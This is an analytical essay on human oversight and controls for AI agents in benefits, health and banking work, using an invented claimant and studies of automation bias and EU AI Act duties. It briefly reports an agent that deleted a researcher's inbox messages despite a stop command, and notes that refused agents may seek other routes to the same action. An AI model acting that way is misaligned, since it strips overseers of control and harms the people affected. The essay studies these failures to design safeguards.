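Propel describes this as an exploratory internal test, not a proper reproducible evaluation. It covered one simple household in two states, and the article doesn't report how many times the testers ran each task or how they scored the results. The testers also stepped in when an agent got stuck. The extra digit was a useful check on the agents, but it was a typing error and not a planned part of the test. The test also didn't compare the agents with people filling in the same form by themselves, who also make mistakes. It is good evidence that these errors can happen, but it can't show how common they are or which product is better.

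A stronger evaluation would give the agents many households, including some with irregular wages, and repeat each application several times. Caseworkers would then mark the finished forms without knowing who had completed them. The evaluation would also compare people who use an agent with people who get no help. Propel points out that 17 million people lost Medicaid for procedural reasons after the pandemic, and a form completed with an imperfect agent may be better than one that is never finished.

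### Who signs for the claimant?

An earlier attempt to automate applications failed because nobody had settled this question with the states. In 2015, Intuit added a feature to its tax program TurboTax that submitted SNAP applications by fax and named Intuit as the applicants' authorised representative. Some states received pages containing only symbols. Intuit soon shut the feature down, leaving families unsure of the status of their applications.

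Propel proposes treating AI agents like one of the kinds of people who already help with government forms. An assister, such as an outreach worker, explains the programme and prepares an application but isn't legally liable for it. A preparer, such as a paid tax adviser, is accountable for what they submit. A representative acts in the applicant's place. Since an AI agent can't be legally liable in the United States, Propel argues that it should be treated as an assister.

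The comparison with human assisters is useful, but an assister usually sits with one person and can see when she looks confused, while an agent may repeat the same misunderstanding with a million people. Propel says that representatives take on the legal risk, but they probably protect claimants less than this suggests, because SNAP's rules normally make the household repay any excess benefits caused by its representative's mistake.

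Under Propel's draft principles, agents would identify applications as AI-assisted and let users keep control of their accounts. Users would also review anything that could affect their eligibility. Labelling these applications would let an office check whether an agent's users lose benefits unusually often, but it could also make staff suspicious of those applications.

The principle "Assist, don't sign" is weaker than its title, because it would let an agent tick a legal acknowledgement as long as the user also sees the complete text. Someone can scroll past a page of legal terms on a phone without understanding any of it. When Dana signs, she also declares that her answers are true, and she may be the only one who knows whether her cousin has moved out. A safer design would let the agent explain each declaration and fill in the facts, then return the form to Dana to confirm and sign. Human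 helpers already work in a similar way. With federal approval, a contractor may record an applicant's signature over the phone and submit her form, but the applicant still makes the declaration herself.

Reporting changes is harder, because an agent can do it all year without Dana opening a form. Propel asks whether agents should monitor people's payroll data and report changes to the state. Such an agent could save Dana from repaying money if she forgot to report a rise in pay. It could also mistake the third payday for a rise and give the office a false statement on her behalf. SNAP households often don't have to report every change between reviews, so an agent that reported them all might cause someone's benefits to be cut earlier than the rules require. Dana would be better off if the agent told her about the extra pay, explained whether she had to report it, and waited for her answer.

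## Does human approval make an agent's actions safe?

Many safeguards in health care, finance and benefits depend on a person approving what software proposes. In Utah doctors check prescription renewals, and in SNAP only a public employee may decide that a household is no longer eligible. The most obvious purpose of approval is to catch errors, such as the third payday in Dana's renewal. It also leaves room for judgement, as when Dana sends a pay slip late because she was in hospital. And it keeps someone answerable, since a named caseworker can explain a decision and change it.

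Approval can serve one of these purposes and fail at the others. If a caseworker signs 300 case closures in a day, the office knows who approved each one, but she can't have checked many of them properly.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 contains the EU's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which would include the benefits agent. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to:

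- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, their own tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It doesn't require this double check before a household loses its food benefits.

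The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A benefits office would be unlikely to meet this duty by choosing a temporary worker who has no power to reopen a case.

These conditions are sensible, but Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. Overseers who know about automation bias can still be subject to it. An agent also may not obey a command to stop. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop. A reliable stop button has to cut off the agent's access to its tools, not just send it another message.

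### How well do people check?

Automation bias can be very strong, even among specialists. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to below 50%.

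Yan's experiment comes closer to supervising an agent. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, purchases and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The agent might read recent bank transactions, buy a $25 lounge pass or permanently delete an old timesheet. Yan compared three arrangements:

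| Arrangement | Participants | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approves or refuses every action | 34 | 40% |
| A model allows some actions and sends the rest to the participant | 44 | 46% |
| The participant sets rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 35 | 60% |

When participants had to approve every action, two in five unrequested actions still went ahead. One of these was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people may have found helpful. Participants approved about 32% of the other unrequested actions. On average, they spent 142 seconds in total on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

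The second group's result casts more doubt on better filtering as a solution. The model caught all seven unrequested actions and sent them to the participants, who still approved nearly half of them. The third group mostly put off their decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

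Nothing real was at stake, and an action can go beyond a request without hurting anyone. Yan also added some participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, which weakens that group's comparison. The result for the first group doesn't depend on those additions. The sessions lasted only a few minutes, so they can't show how months of such prompts affect reviewers.

A human check can make a system less accurate. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions with help from a language model that gave its own guess. One group got 69% right, significantly less than the model did alone. Participants who also received arguments did better than that group when the model's guess was wrong, so the information that accompanies a proposal can affect how well people judge it.

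Approval fatigue is a related problem, in which people stop paying attention because software asks for their approval too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do (some cases involved both). Reports of trouble can't show how often approval fails, and these concerned computer files, not patients or claimants. But a caseworker who sees only "Update eligibility record?" also can't tell what the action would do, because the prompt doesn't mention Dana's paydays.

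Fatigue also makes it risky to treat past approvals as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep work moving. If a benefits office let its agent close cases alone after 1,000 approvals in a row, it might be relying on approvals from a reviewer who was too tired to check the cases properly.

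People do improve some decisions. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which child protection workers received an algorithm's advice while choosing which reports to investigate. The researchers estimated that workers and the algorithm together would make more efficient and equitable decisions than the algorithm alone, although the trial did not test full automation. In benefits work, *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

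The workers in these two trials did the task themselves, which may be easier to do well than approving an action that software is about to take. None of these experiments tested staff who approve a working agent's actions in a hospital, bank or benefits office.

### Do people lose the skills they need?

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the underlying problem in industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch and take over when something goes wrong. But the operator loses the skill of running the process by hand and no longer knows its current state in detail. Operators get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable, although the rare failures are likely to be the hardest cases.

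Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which says that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. The person moves from doing the work to approving it, and starts to take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. Over time she practises the task less, and a newcomer may never learn it.

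They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate an agent. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training rewards the agent for writing more of them, which makes mistakes even harder for the next reviewer to notice.

Some of this rests on direct observation. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may have caused part of the fall. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced developers treated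 an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

Mitchell and colleagues' evidence from brain recordings is weaker. It shows reduced connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but it doesn't show that they became less able to check an agent. The feedback loop is an inference, and the researchers present it as a potential one. To test the main claim, researchers would have to spend months following people who approve agents' actions and measure how many errors they catch over time.

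The slogan is also partly wrong about why people lose skills. Dana's caseworkers would forget how to average irregular wages because the agent does it for them, and they would forget just as quickly if nobody reviewed its work. Review that made them redo the calculation now and then would slow the loss.

People may learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two cases differ because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas the user has to approve an agent's action in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Caseworkers who handle the same kind of renewal every day may well learn where the agent tends to go wrong, if someone tells them about the errors they missed.

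### Reviewing 10,000 actions a day

In this invented example, agents at a large benefits agency take 10,000 actions a day, and 100 of them (1%) are wrong. Reviewing each action takes two minutes, so reviewing them all takes 333 hours, a full day's work for about 42 people. If the reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 40 wrong actions still take effect each day.

Suppose instead that a program flags a tenth of the actions for review, and that these contain 70 of the 100 errors. The reviews now take 33 hours, a tenth as long as before. About one flagged action in 14 is wrong, compared with one in 100 before, so assume the reviewers stay alert and catch 90% of the errors they see. They stop 63 and miss 7. The other 30 errors were never flagged, so 37 take effect, slightly fewer than when people reviewed every action.

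The share of errors that the agency stops is the share that the program flags multiplied by the share of flagged errors that reviewers catch. Here it is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Full review stops 60%, so if reviewers catch 90% of flagged errors, the program must flag at least two thirds of all errors to match it. The table shows the results when the program flags fewer errors or the reviewers are less careful.

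| Review | Hours | Errors that reviewers see | Errors they catch | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions, catching 60% | 333 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| A tenth, good flagging, catching 90% | 33 | 70 | 63 | 37 |
| A tenth, weak flagging, catching 90% | 33 | 40 | 36 | 64 |
| A tenth, chosen at random, catching 90% | 33 | 10 | 9 | 91 |
| A tenth, good flagging, catching 54% | 33 | 70 | 38 | 62 |

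The last row uses roughly the rate at which people in Yan's second group refused unrequested actions. They were doing a different task, so the rate is only a reason not to take 90% for granted.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which reviewers tire. In its comparison, a system that sends a person 500 actions a day has a worse outcome than one that sends five. The safest review rate in the model is below 100%. These results were calculated from scored data, not observed in people at work, so they support the general argument more than any particular rate.

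Reviewers also block correct actions. If they block 2% of the correct actions they review, full review blocks 198 a day, while reviewing only the flagged tenth blocks about 19. In a benefits office, a blocked action might be a family's first payment.

Selective review also has a serious weakness, because the 30 unflagged errors may not be spread evenly. A program that flags cases where the agent seems unsure would miss Dana's, because the total of 2,850 dollars didn't look doubtful to the agent. All the households with three paydays could go without review for the same reason. To find such a pattern, the agency could also check 200 randomly chosen unflagged actions a day. This would take about seven more hours a day, and over 20 working days the sample would contain about 13 errors. If most of them involved fortnightly wages, someone would probably notice.

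The totals also count every error equally, so the agency would still have good reason to send every closure to a caseworker, even those the program rated safe.

### What does human review cost?

At $30 an hour, full review in this example would cost $10,000 a day and selective review $1,000, so managers have a strong incentive to review less. In an opinion piece in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of MongoDB reports that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent. He warns that requiring approval too broadly can undermine the efficiency automation is meant to create.

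The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, and Pan quotes it correctly. It is a share of variable costs, which exclude the computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so it is not a share of everything a bank spends on an agent. If those fixed costs were half the total, oversight would account for 35 to 38% of it. McKinsey presents the figure as its own analysis and gives no sample or method. It also expects experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs when the agent opens accounts for new customers, which is a different task.

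Agents can still save money when human review makes up a high share of their cost. In McKinsey's illustration of opening an account, the total cost falls from about $50–150 per customer to about $10–30, even with two to four teams of people providing oversight. The share also depends on other costs. In November 2026, CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* reported that banks' spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, could easily reach 20% of their total labour costs. Higher token spending would reduce review's share even if reviewers did the same work.

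McKinsey advises companies to redesign workflows so that fewer cases need expensive human attention. This is good advice if the agent makes fewer mistakes as a result. But a manager can also reduce the number of reviews by flagging fewer cases, and the saving would look the same in the accounts. Pan suggests collecting evidence on where reviewers catch serious problems and where they only add delay, which would help distinguish the two kinds of saving.

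### Can better design help reviewers?

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a randomised test of something close to selective review. Each clinician assessed nine patient cases, the last six with help from an AI model. One group saw all the model's predictions. The other saw only some, and decided alone where a prediction was withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but it increased false negatives, where a clinician misses a condition the patient has. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A caseworker could make the same mistake about an action that nobody flagged.

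Deliberate friction makes people think before they see or accept a machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. Their designs, such as asking people for their own answer first, reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. In Dana's case, a caseworker would enter her own estimate of the monthly income before the screen showed the agent's figure of 2,850 dollars. To make the estimate, she would have to look at the pay slips, and she might well see the third payday. This would take too long for 10,000 actions but not for the riskiest few hundred.

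*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests an easier change, which is to show in the prompt whether someone can undo the action. For Dana's closure, the prompt could state that her next payment will stop on Friday. This proposal still needs testing.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. Research on other monitoring jobs supports breaks, but they offer no trial of rotation among people who review AI agents. Working without AI also helps staff keep the skills to process renewals themselves, which the office will need if it has to switch the agent off.

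Airports have long tested baggage screeners by using software to insert fake weapons into X-ray images and record whether the screener notices. Mitchell and colleagues propose using planted errors to test people who review agents' actions. If a benefits office planted 50 errors and its reviewers caught 45, the catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78 to 97%. The office could then use a measured catch rate in the calculation above instead of an assumed one. It would have to make sure that no planted error reached a real claimant. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers would learn to spot the fakes. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge staff.

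An agent can also stop and ask when it is uncertain. Anthropic's programming agent does this more often on complex tasks, but that finding doesn't show whether it asks at the right moments. This safeguard would not have helped Dana, because the agent was not uncertain about her income. Automated reviewers, such as the tiers of agents tested on health care cases, can catch some errors that an agent overlooks, unless they share its blind spots.

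Refusal can fail too. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when someone denies a request. If a caseworker refuses to close Dana's case, the agent might suspend it instead, which would still stop the payment. The caseworker's refusal therefore has to block any action that would stop the payment, not just one tool call.

Some critics doubt that better support for reviewers is enough. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that people can't perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies make faulty government algorithms look legitimate. He would shift the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. The evidence on reviewers gives his argument considerable support. An agency that can't show how many errors its staff catch shouldn't use their signatures as proof that its agent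 is safe. Kandikatla and Radeljić also cite a warning that clinicians and patients can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures in a system they couldn't understand.

The affected person can sometimes help prevent errors that a tired reviewer would miss. Kandikatla and Radeljić mention research suggesting that patients who take part in decisions about possible skin cancer can help doctors resist automation bias, although the patients' contribution is mainly psychological. Dana's contribution would be factual, because if the office sent her its calculation before changing her record, she could see at once that it had counted three paydays. But a claimant who is in hospital or can't read the letter would still need a caseworker to check the case.

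## Which technical and institutional controls have been proposed?

Some controls work even when the reviewer is tired. If the benefits agent has no way to change Dana's status, a tired caseworker can't mistakenly let it stop her payment. Engineers have used most of these controls in ordinary software for decades. It is much less clear how well they protect people from AI agents, because no published trial seems to have measured their effect in a working hospital, bank or benefits office.

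### Permissions and limits

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access and powers its task requires. In Dana's case, the payroll tool would return only the dates and amounts of her pay, and the agent could read her eligibility record but not edit it, so the wrong income figure would have stayed in a draft. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), general guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats the difference between reading and writing as an important factor in an agent's risk. It also notes that an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing can do anything a person could do there. An office that wants narrow permissions should therefore give its agent tools with fixed functions instead.

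Least privilege doesn't prevent mistakes within the agent's permitted work, such as miscounting paydays. A draft can also have the effect of a decision if another program acts on it, so the office has to check what happens to everything the agent produces.

The system that holds the records should enforce the restriction. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises organisations to build approval requirements into the system where possible, instead of relying on the prompt. Staff should also attempt forbidden actions before launch to see whether the restrictions hold. This advice comes from agencies and companies that had experimented with OpenClaw, not from a controlled test. But least privilege requires less evidence to justify than most controls, because an agent can't misuse a power it doesn't have. Some live programmes already restrict agents this way.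 For example, Utah's prescribing AI can renew only the drugs on a fixed list, although nobody has compared its results with those of a less restricted system.

Limits on amount and rate restrict how much an agent can do before someone notices a problem. Suppose an agent closes 200 cases an hour, 5% of them wrongly, and staff discover the fault after two eight-hour days. By then the agent has wrongly closed 160 cases. With a limit of 50 closures a day, it would have wrongly closed 5.

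Such a limit would not have helped Dana if she was one of the five. Limits on money also don't prevent losses like hers, because they restrict outgoing payments, and her agent stopped one. Banks have long capped transfers and card spending, but there seems to be no published evidence on how well similar caps contain an agent's errors in benefits or health care.

### Delaying, undoing and stopping actions

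Delayed execution puts a waiting period between the agent's decision and its effect. The office could delay each closure for ten days after sending the household the calculation. Banks already use delays against fraud. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours while they investigate.

A delay is useful only if someone reviews the action during it. Otherwise the closure goes ahead on the tenth day anyway. Delays can also do harm, for instance to a family waiting for its first payment. The office should therefore delay actions that take something away and let helpful ones through.

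Rollback restores data to their state before the agent acted. The software has to save the old values and track which other systems have used the new ones. If the school has already ended free meals for Dana's children, correcting her benefits file won't restart the meals. IMDA notes that changes are harder to reverse once they create further obligations, such as a contract. In a benefits office, a proper rollback would have to include making the missed payment.

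An emergency stop halts the agent, but it can leave work half done. If staff stop the agent after it has changed Dana's record but before her letter goes out, she loses the payment without an explanation. A safer design would keep payments going until someone had checked every unfinished case.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others had no documented stop option even though they run autonomously. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all the agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The researchers read the documentation and didn't test the stop options. There also seem to be no published tests of delay, rollback or emergency stops for AI agents in live use in sensitive domains.

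### Permissions for the benefits agent

In the invented case, the office could combine these controls by sorting the agent's actions as follows.

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Read | The renewal form, last year's record, the income rules, and the dates and amounts of wages for the period under review |
| Draft | An income calculation that lists every payday, a letter to the household, a proposed decision |
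| Do alone, because staff can undo it | Attach a document to the file, put a case in a caseworker's queue, extend a deadline |
| Do only after a caseworker approves | Send a letter about eligibility, change who belongs to the household, reduce or stop a benefit, close a case |
| Never do | Change the bank account that receives the benefit, sign for a claimant, decide an appeal, edit its own permissions or action records |

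The payroll request doesn't fit neatly into any row. It only reads data, but it reveals to an outside company that the office is checking Dana, and nobody can undo that disclosure. Approving each request separately would take a lot of time and catch very few problems. The office could instead approve a standing rule that allows one request per renewal, for a fixed set of fields.

With these permissions, the agent would still miscalculate Dana's income. But it would have to send a caseworker a proposal listing three paydays, and her payment would continue until the caseworker decided.

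Dayos, a company that automates office work, used a similar scheme for its own IT requests, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample of them. Engineers must approve the agent's fixes for another 30%. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

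Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, and a badly handled password reset is far less serious than a missed food payment. If caseworkers at a benefits office have no time to review case closures, the office should not let the agent close cases.

### Agent identity and action records

If an agent closes a client's file using a caseworker's login, the office's records will show that the caseworker closed it. Giving each agent its own identity avoids this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a project to look for ways to trace an action to the agent that took it and then to the person who authorized the agent, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

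NIST wants to adapt existing standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect. OAuth lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password, such as letting a travel app add flights to a calendar. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is. With an adapted version of these standards, Dana could let the agent on her phone upload pay slips until 30 June but not sign her renewal. The benefits office could verify both limits before accepting anything from the agent.

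Few agents identify themselves this clearly. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent digitally signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from. Such a signature proves which product sent a form, but not that Dana authorised the submission. Six of the agents presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a benefits office might not be able to tell their forms from ones people filled in themselves.

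Proof of identity and authority would keep a stranger's agent out of Dana's file, but her own agent could still enter the wrong income while acting within its authority. The standards for such proof are well established for ordinary software, but NIST's work on agents is still a proposal, and there seem to be no published results from a live benefits system.

An action record lists each tool call, its input and result, the time, the software version and anyone who approved the call. In Dana's case, it would show the three paydays, the total of $2,850 and when her status changed. It should contain this evidence, not just the agent's own explanation, which may be wrong.

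Records of an agent's actions help staff find and correct harm afterwards, though they don't prevent it on their own. OpenAI discovered the Australian Medicare breach, which nobody had noticed at the time, by reviewing past runs, but did not document it until 54 days after it happened. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found detailed traces of actions for only 10 of the 30 agents.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers to keep the records for at least six months. Dana's office renews cases once a year, so an error could easily surface after the records were gone. Keeping them longer would help her appeal, but it would also leave more copies of her wage data for someone to steal or misuse.

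### Impact assessment under Article 27

Institutional controls determine whether an organisation should use an agent at all, and who outside it can find out what the agent does. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, except when they use AI for critical infrastructure. It also covers companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Dana's office would have to:

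1. Describe the process in which it will use the system. This should cover the whole renewal, including how the payment system reacts when the agent changes a record.
2. State how long and how often it will use the system, for example every working day for two years.
3. Identify the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected, including children in the household and people with irregular wages.
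4. Identify the specific risks of harm to each group, using information that the provider must supply.
5. Describe how people will oversee the system, following the provider's instructions.
6. Set out what it will do if the risks materialise, including who is in charge and how people can complain.

The office must then send the results to the regulator on a standard form, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. If it has already assessed the risks to personal data under the GDPR, the new assessment supplements the earlier one.

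Dana's problem could go unnoticed at the third step, because an office could truthfully write that the system affects "people on low incomes" without thinking about how often they are paid. Article 27 also does not specifically require the office to test the agent on past files.

Agents can also change after the assessment. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use and that its risks stay fairly stable. Article 27 requires an update when something in the assessment changes, and giving an agent a new tool for suspending payments should clearly count. It is less clear whether an update is required when the supplier replaces the underlying model but the office's process looks the same. Nobody yet knows how well these assessments work, because the duty doesn't start until December 2027.

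### Staged release

In a staged release, an organisation gives an agent more cases or more power only after the agent has done well with fewer cases or less power. IMDA recommends this, together with continuous monitoring, because organisations can't anticipate every risk. A benefits office might first run the agent on old files, then let it work alongside caseworkers without affecting anyone's payments, and then use it for real renewals in one county.

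An agent that succeeds at one stage may fail at the next. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude model ran a vending machine in the company's office and lost money. A later version, with better models and closer oversight, did much better there. When the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. These were informal experiments with little at stake, but they suggest that a benefits office should also test its agent in places where staff and claimants behave differently from those at the first site.

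A pilot also has to last long enough to include the conditions that cause errors. No one paid every second Friday had three paydays in any month from February to April 2026, so an agent that checked only those months' wages could have handled thousands of renewals without making the mistake that ended Dana's benefit.

Utah's prescription programme is a live example of staged release, but it has no comparison group to show whether the stages prevented any harm.

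### Audits and what developers disclose

An independent auditor can look for problems that the developer has missed or does not want to find. In Dana's office, the auditor would need the action records to compare errors between groups. An audit can soon be out of date because it covers the agent as it was configured at the time. The latest version of IMDA's framework adds advice on managing changes, partly because small changes can have large effects in complex systems.

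Under the AI Act, the provider of a benefits agent will generally check for itself that the system meets the requirements before it goes on sale, with no outside audit required. Independent bodies are involved mainly in assessing some biometric systems. A benefits office that wants more assurance has to arrange it itself or rely on what the developer discloses.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* shows that developers disclose very little about safety testing. It covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents (12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms), chosen from 95 candidates. It uses public information up to 31 December 2025. Companies had four weeks to submit corrections, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

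The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. They found no information about tests by outsiders for 23, and could document such tests for only three (Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex). They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries were empty. Business platforms, which a hospital or benefits office might well buy, had the largest share of empty entries, at about two thirds.

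Tests of a language model alone reveal little about what happens when it can edit records. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents showed frontier levels of autonomy, but developers disclosed safety tests of the whole agent for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The main paper is inconsistent on this point, because one passage says only two products have a dedicated safety report.

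A company may test its agent without publishing the results, so these counts measure how much companies disclose, not how safe their agents are. The counts also leave out agents built for one field, such as clinical products. Agents have developed quickly since December 2025, so some of the gaps may have closed.

### Contracts, public registers and incident reports

Buyers can use contracts to get information that developers don't publish. Dana's office could demand results from tests of the agent with its actual tools and permissions, access to records of the agent's actions, and notice before the supplier changes the model. It could also reserve the right to bring in an auditor. The EU has published model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, but their use is voluntary, and a small buyer may have trouble getting a large supplier to accept them.

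Public registers let outsiders find out that a system is in use. Under the AI Act, public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database and include a summary of the Article 27 assessment. Dana, a journalist or a claimants' group could learn from it that the benefits office uses an agent and ask about its errors. Private banks don't have this duty as deployers, and entries on policing and migration go in a section the public can't see. Dana also couldn't find out from a register entry what the agent did in her case.

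Incident reports can warn other organisations before they repeat a failure. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to regulators, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner if someone has died. A deployer that finds a serious incident must also inform the provider and the regulator. Serious incidents include grave harm to someone's health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A thousand unlawful closures with a common cause would probably qualify, but Dana's alone is less certain to.

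In the Medicare case, OpenAI notified Services Australia 29 days after documenting the breach internally, almost twice the EU's normal limit. The EU rule would not have applied to this breach in Australia, but the delay shows how slow voluntary reporting can be. A deadline doesn't help if nobody has noticed the incident, and the AI Act doesn't require reports of near misses, such as a wrongful closure that a caseworker catches in time.

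There is no good evidence that any of these institutional controls work for AI agents in sensitive domains. Some are too new to have been tested, and others have been used mainly with simpler systems.

### Guidance in the UK, Singapore and the United States

In the UK, the DRCF's March 2026 paper is mainly about which existing laws apply to agents. The DRCF's four member regulators agree that agents are subject to those laws. For example, a shop's agent that answers complaints, offers credit and searches other websites could come under all four regulators. The paper also recommends clear thresholds at which an agent must ask for human approval, such as before it provides payment details.

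Some companies told the DRCF that they couldn't practically monitor every step of a system with many agents, and suggested that oversight focus on outcomes. That would take less work, but a benefits office that checked only final decisions might see nothing odd about Dana's, because the income on file was above the limit.

The DRCF says its paper does not indicate current or future policy, but the laws it describes are binding. UK data protection law already requires organisations to carry out an assessment before using personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The competition regulator can fine companies that break consumer law, whether a person or an AI agent dealt with the customer.

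Singapore's framework is more practical. It explains how to judge whether a task suits an agent, limit the agent's powers, make people accountable, test the agent and train its users. IMDA revised it in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, some tasks are better left to software with fixed rules, which might be true of the calculation that the benefits agent got wrong. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents the framework as guidance, and the law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. It isn't binding, unlike the data protection and financial laws that apply alongside it.

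NIST's concept paper addresses the narrower technical problem of identifying an agent and verifying its authority. It proposes a project and creates no duties. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, though a law or contract can make them compulsory.

Of the rules discussed here, those in the AI Act come closest to a binding set of controls for agents, but most of them will not apply to many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. Dana's office would have to assess its agent, keep records and arrange human oversight, but the company behind the agent on her phone might have to do none of these things under the Act.

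## Who is answerable when an agent causes harm, and how can a person contest it?

In the invented case, nobody read Dana's letter before the agent stopped her food benefit. Now suppose a caseworker had first approved the closure, one of 300 she signed that day. Dana wants her money back and wants to know whose fault it was. The law often treats these as separate questions, so the benefits office may owe her the payment even if nobody there was careless.

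### Four parties to one closure

How far each party is answerable depends on what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the benefits agent | That agents misread data | How the agent works out monthly income, and what the approval screen shows | Tested the agent on a full year of fortnightly wages |
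| Benefits office (deployer) | How its claimants are paid | Whether to use the agent, what it may change, and how many closures each caseworker reviews | Tried the agent on last year's files, and sent Dana the calculation first |
| Caseworker | What the screen showed, an income of 2,850 dollars | One approval | Opened the pay slips |
| Dana, who used her own agent to fill in the form | Her own paydays | Her answers | Very little, because nobody showed her the calculation |

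The office is the most responsible, because it gave the agent the power to stop payments and could easily have found the mistake beforehand. The developer's responsibility depends on what it sold. A company that markets a product for benefits offices should expect that some people are paid fortnightly. The firm that trained the underlying language model is less directly involved and may not know that the office exists. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model providers can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects the model to particular tools, while the companies that build on the model depend on its provider for information about its limits.

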